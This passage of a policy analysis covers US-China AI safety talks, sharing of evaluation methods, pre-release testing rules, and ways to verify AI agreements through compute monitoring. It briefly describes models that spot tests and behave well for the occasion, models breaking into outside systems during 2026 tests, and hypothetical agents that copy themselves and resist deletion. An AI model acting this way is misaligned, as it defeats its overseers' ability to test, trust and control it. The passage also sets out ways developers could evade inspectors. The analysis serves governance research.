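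According to the Lowy Institute's analysis, the armed forces would have to fill in the details of the Lima promise through their own channels. Those channels are working again. Xinhua reports that officers from both countries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. In September, China's defence minister, Dong Jun, had called for more dialogue as rivalry over AI grows, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). But the published Chinese summaries of the officers' meetings do not mention AI.

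A second set of talks, on safety at sea, took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while the presidents were in Shenzhen. China's Ministry of National Defense says the officers reviewed how well both sides had followed their code of conduct for encounters between ships and aircraft, and settled the topics for 2027. The two sides could add uncrewed vessels to those topics, and agree that none will fire on the other country's crewed ships or aircraft unless a person has ordered that particular shot. This would be a much smaller promise than the one Bessent described, but it would be clear enough for captains to follow.

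## Whether rivals can share testing methods and check each other's promises

A government cannot see from outside whether a rival's drones wait for human approval, and it would find it almost as hard to see whether the rival's companies had tested a model before releasing it. Bessent's plan to exchange "best practices" for testing largely avoids this problem, because exchanging methods commits neither government to anything the other would have to check. But a good test for a dangerous ability can also help someone develop that ability.

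### What testers do before a release

Testers first choose which dangers to look for, such as whether a model can hack into a bank or help an amateur make a pathogen, and then decide how to measure each one. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues mention four common methods in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. A human uplift study measures how much a model helps by comparing volunteers who attempt a task with it to others who attempt it without it. An agent evaluation gives the model tools and a goal, such as entering a copy of a company's network, and records how far it gets. Red teams try to make the model misbehave.

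A model may do badly only because testers asked it in the wrong way, so they try to draw out its best performance, which researchers call elicitation. For example, adding "think step by step" to a question greatly improved language models' results on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers have since built this instruction into their products, so a technique that helps testers also made the models more useful.

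The developer compares the results with the level of risk it is prepared to accept, adds safeguards if necessary, and tests again. Singer describes the tests in both countries as new and largely unstandardised. A model can get an inflated score because the questions were in its training data, or behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Neither country has solved these problems, so American officials can learn from their Chinese counterparts as well as teach them.

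### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and 21 colleagues, including Singer, ask whether any joint work on AI safety could advance AI's abilities everywhere, help the rival in particular to catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They rate these risks for four areas of work as follows.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
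|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Methods of verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They conclude that protocols and verification research are the best areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they would not rule out the other two. Bessent's "best practices" for testing could fall under either protocols or evaluations, so the risk depends on how much detail officials go into.

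For a test of whether a model can attack a power company, officials could safely discuss how long the testers should have, whether they should get a version of the model without safeguards, what result should delay a release, and when an update is large enough to require a new test. They should withhold the most effective prompts, the software flaws the model found, and any details of real power networks. Scores are harder to classify. The other country would learn of a danger from a high score, but its developers would also learn that the ability is within reach. Even the test alone, without any results, can guide a developer who wants a model to become good at the task.

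Bucknall and colleagues did not try to rate the benefits, an important gap because the safest exchange may also be the least informative. Protocols are safe to share mainly because they record what both sides already know. A Cold War case suggests that officials can sometimes share something that is both safe and informative. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. They were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons. In AI, the closest equivalent may be a better way to contain a model during a test, which Sheehan has suggested as a subject for the talks. A company could use it without learning how to train a stronger model.

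*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from an international meeting of scientists, compares such cooperation to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information while competing for customers. It lists some risk evaluations among the promising subjects for cooperation, though it cites Bucknall and colleagues, who considered evaluations one of the riskier areas. The two positions are compatible if rivals share only tests on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model makes false or biased statements. But Bessent entered the talks because of hacking and terrorism, and governments most need to protect their tests for these.

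### What unofficial talks have settled

American and Chinese scientists already work together a good deal. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

Experts in unofficial dialogues have mostly worked on a common vocabulary. More than 30 people from the two countries met in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025 and discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), an account from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Participants included Colin Kahl, whom CISS describes as a former American deputy defence secretary. The experts used specific cases to compare measures for managing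 risk and to better understand what each side means by "loss of control". They also acted out scenarios about non-state actors and about AI systems that behave inconsistently, and discussed AI and nuclear weapons in light of the Lima statement.

Two delegations could easily mean different things by "loss of control". An AI agent that leaves its test environment has escaped control in one sense, though its developer may be able to switch it off within minutes. A model that copies itself to other computers and resists deletion would be much more serious. Chinese officials also use "controllable" more broadly. Kimmel points out that when Xi called in July for "secure and controllable" AI, he may have been thinking not only of users' safety but also of protection against foreign threats or of China's own technology industry. Sorting cases into tiers by severity is a sensible way to handle this,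 because people can agree how serious an event is before they agree what to call it.

CISS, which has an interest in presenting its own meeting as a success, reports better mutual understanding in Dubai but no agreed definition or list of tiers. Still, the discussion went further than official wording. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records that in 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Few officials could use that phrase to decide whether to delay a release.

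Another unofficial series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has produced more definite statements. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that scientists at its Beijing meeting proposed "red lines" against AI systems that replicate themselves or deceive regulators. A later meeting in Venice recommended research on verification. The scientists could not commit their governments, but officials could use these statements as a starting text.

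Siddiqui and colleagues also looked for common ground in documents that governments and companies had written for domestic readers. They compared 44 American and Chinese documents line by line in the original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The result is encouraging but dated, because they collected the documents in April 2024 and Trump has since revoked one of the most important American ones, Biden's executive order on AI.

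### What developers must do before release

That order had required American developers to give the government their safety test results before a release. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*, and at the end of the year issued another order that sought to stop states from contradicting a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Mythos then prompted a return to testing. The table compares the main arrangements in the two countries, drawing mostly on Asia Society's study of their bureaucracies.

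| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National requirement before release | None; an order of June 2026 encourages developers to give officials up to 30 days' access | A security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator |
| What officials look for | Mainly hacking ability, using a secret benchmark | Mainly problems with content, data and public security |
| Other dangers | Nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for weapons risks since 2024 | Official guidance from 2025 covers weapons and loss of control |
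| Government testers | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which cannot block a release | No single body that specialises in frontier models |

China therefore has the firmer legal duty, while American agencies have more experience testing for the dangers both governments say they want to discuss. CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. In China, the strongest testers work at institutes such as Shanghai AI Lab, which have less regular access to companies' models and no power over releases.

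Companies in China have also signed a voluntary AI safety commitment. An industry alliance organised it, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), and Bucknall and colleagues cite an announcement that 17 companies were in the first group to sign.

Calling the American system "voluntary" is slightly misleading. Asia Society describes how the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. An American developer may therefore find it unwise to refuse a test, even though the law allows it to. But the benchmark is secret, so neither the developer nor a Chinese official can look up the standard the developer has to meet.

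Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which the Chinese news outlet Caixin published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, proposes these duties as the dialogue's next topic. Abiri reasons that the incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He adds that an idea that has become US policy stands in the way. He may well mean the belief that rules would make the country lose its lead. The administration's 2025 action plan, which Domino Theory quotes, calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

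Abiri's topic is a good one because each government could learn from the other's weakness. China could extend its compulsory assessment to hacking and biological weapons, and the United States could make its tests a legal duty. Neither would need to copy the other's rules on speech or reveal its own benchmark. However, duties tied to a release come too late for some accidents. When companies' models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, the developers were doing the testing that such a duty would require. A common standard would have to cover how companies run the tests as well as whether they run them.

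### Exchanges, promises and the need to check

If Chinese officials describe a red-team method that does not work, American testers will discover this when they try it. They will have lost some time but given up nothing in return. This is why Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander prefer such exchanges to a negotiation. Officials need to be more careful with claims about results, because a government could describe a dangerous model as safe to make its rival relax. A method that others can try is therefore more useful than a reassuring score.

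Promises that each country would want to keep anyway, such as the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, need little checking. A joint promise to test every frontier model before release needs more, because each side would want to know that the other's companies were not saving months by skipping the tests. Open-weight models make part of this easier, because American testers can download a Chinese model and compare its behaviour with its developer's claims. But they could do so only after the release, when nobody could recall the model. Chinese testers have no equivalent way to check a closed American model, and Asia Society notes that Washington tends to see their requests for access as attempts to obtain American technology.

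Reliable verification matters most for promises to train less or to hold back a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that states may refuse to limit themselves at all if they cannot check on each other.

### What inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four questions. Did the developer produce the model the way it claims? Did the model get the test results the developer reports? Can the operators of known data centres account for everything their chips have done? Does anyone have chips in places inspectors do not know about?

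Computing power is the natural place to start checking promises, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and usually a large building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control chips, from those a government could use immediately to those that are only ideas. The table combines these ratings with the other technical studies discussed here.

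| Method | What it could check | Readiness | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Whether large data centres exist | Usable now | Little that a rival could not already see |
| Inspectors' visits | The number and type of chips on a site | Usable now | Equipment, layout and security systems |
| Cloud companies' records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now, if the company cooperates | Customers and the scale of their projects |
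| Signals that locate chips | Whether chips are where the owner says | Near term | The sites of important computers |
| Devices that record network traffic | Whether chips did only the declared work | Early designs | Models and data, if the device leaks |
| Counters inside chips | How many calculations the chips did | Needs research | The size of each training run |
| Replayed training records | Whether a declared run produced the model | Needs research | Parts of the model and its training data |
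| Secure areas inside chips | Whether a test ran and what it found | Needs research | Only the result, if the security holds |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any of the above | Usable now, with uncertain results | Whatever employees know |

Inspectors would replay only small pieces of a training run, because a full run can occupy thousands of chips for months. During training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record the data used between them. An inspector would pick one interval, start from the earlier copy, repeat the recorded steps and check whether they produced the later copy. A developer who faked the records would need them to pass this test for any interval the inspector chose. Researchers have not yet shown that this is impossible, and the two governments would need a computer they both trusted to run the replay.

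A secure area inside a chip could let a developer prove that a particular test had run and produced a particular score, without showing anyone the model. In April 2026 Ansari judged this technology better suited to small checks on single chips than to the hundreds or thousands used to train a frontier model. An inspector could also verify the score and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model, if it had recognised the test and behaved well for the occasion. Baker and colleagues accept that verification does not solve the separate problem of choosing rules that reduce the danger.

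Monitoring devices outside the chips may be easier for China to accept than features inside them. American companies design the leading chips, so Chinese officials would have to trust an American product to report accurately on Chinese laboratories. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would capture the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips, so that it could be checked later in a way both sides trust. Engineers from both countries could examine the gateway, and operators could attach some versions to chips they already own.

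### Hidden chips and the time it would take

Inspectors can check only the computers they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a data centre must be to escape detection. They measure size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so satellites can usually find it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

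How much this matters depends on the limit that inspectors have to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. An H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at full speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of them would take about a month to reach 10²⁵, and 1,000 would reach 10²⁴ in the same time. A developer could therefore break the strictest limit in a month at a site that satellites would probably miss, but would need a far larger one to break the loosest. Limits will also have to fall over time, because better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

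Developers could train a model across several small, linked sites instead of one large one. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that progress in such distributed training makes it harder to exempt small groups of chips from monitoring.

Sales records help fill the gap. The research group Epoch AI, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners, and these are the kind American officials would most want to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their satellite detection threshold rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may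 be able to do better. They also leave aside how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the hardest part politically. A full list of a country's data centres would help an air force choose targets as much as it would help inspectors.

A promise covering only the very largest training runs is therefore the most realistic one to verify, and even that would require more access than either government has offered. Stricter limits would need the tools that Ansari finds least developed. One estimate in Ansari's survey is that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build reliable counters into their products, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies began now, the counters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. By then China may be making more of its own advanced chips, in which case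 inspectors could no longer rely on tracking the output of a few foreign factories.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful that several imperfect methods could back one another up. A developer that fooled the network device would still have to make its electricity use match the false data and keep its employees quiet. They consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the quickest to set up, but admit that nobody knows how well these would work. An engineer in a Chinese laboratory would take an enormous risk by reporting a violation to Americans, and an American engineer might hesitate to help Beijing.

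The two governments could study these problems together before promising to limit anything. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when each country let the other measure one of its underground nuclear tests. The experiment helped win acceptance for a treaty limiting the size of such tests, which the two governments had signed 14 years earlier. For AI, engineers could begin with a harmless model and a small group of ordinary chips in a neutral country. One team would try to hide a training run, and the other would try to find it.
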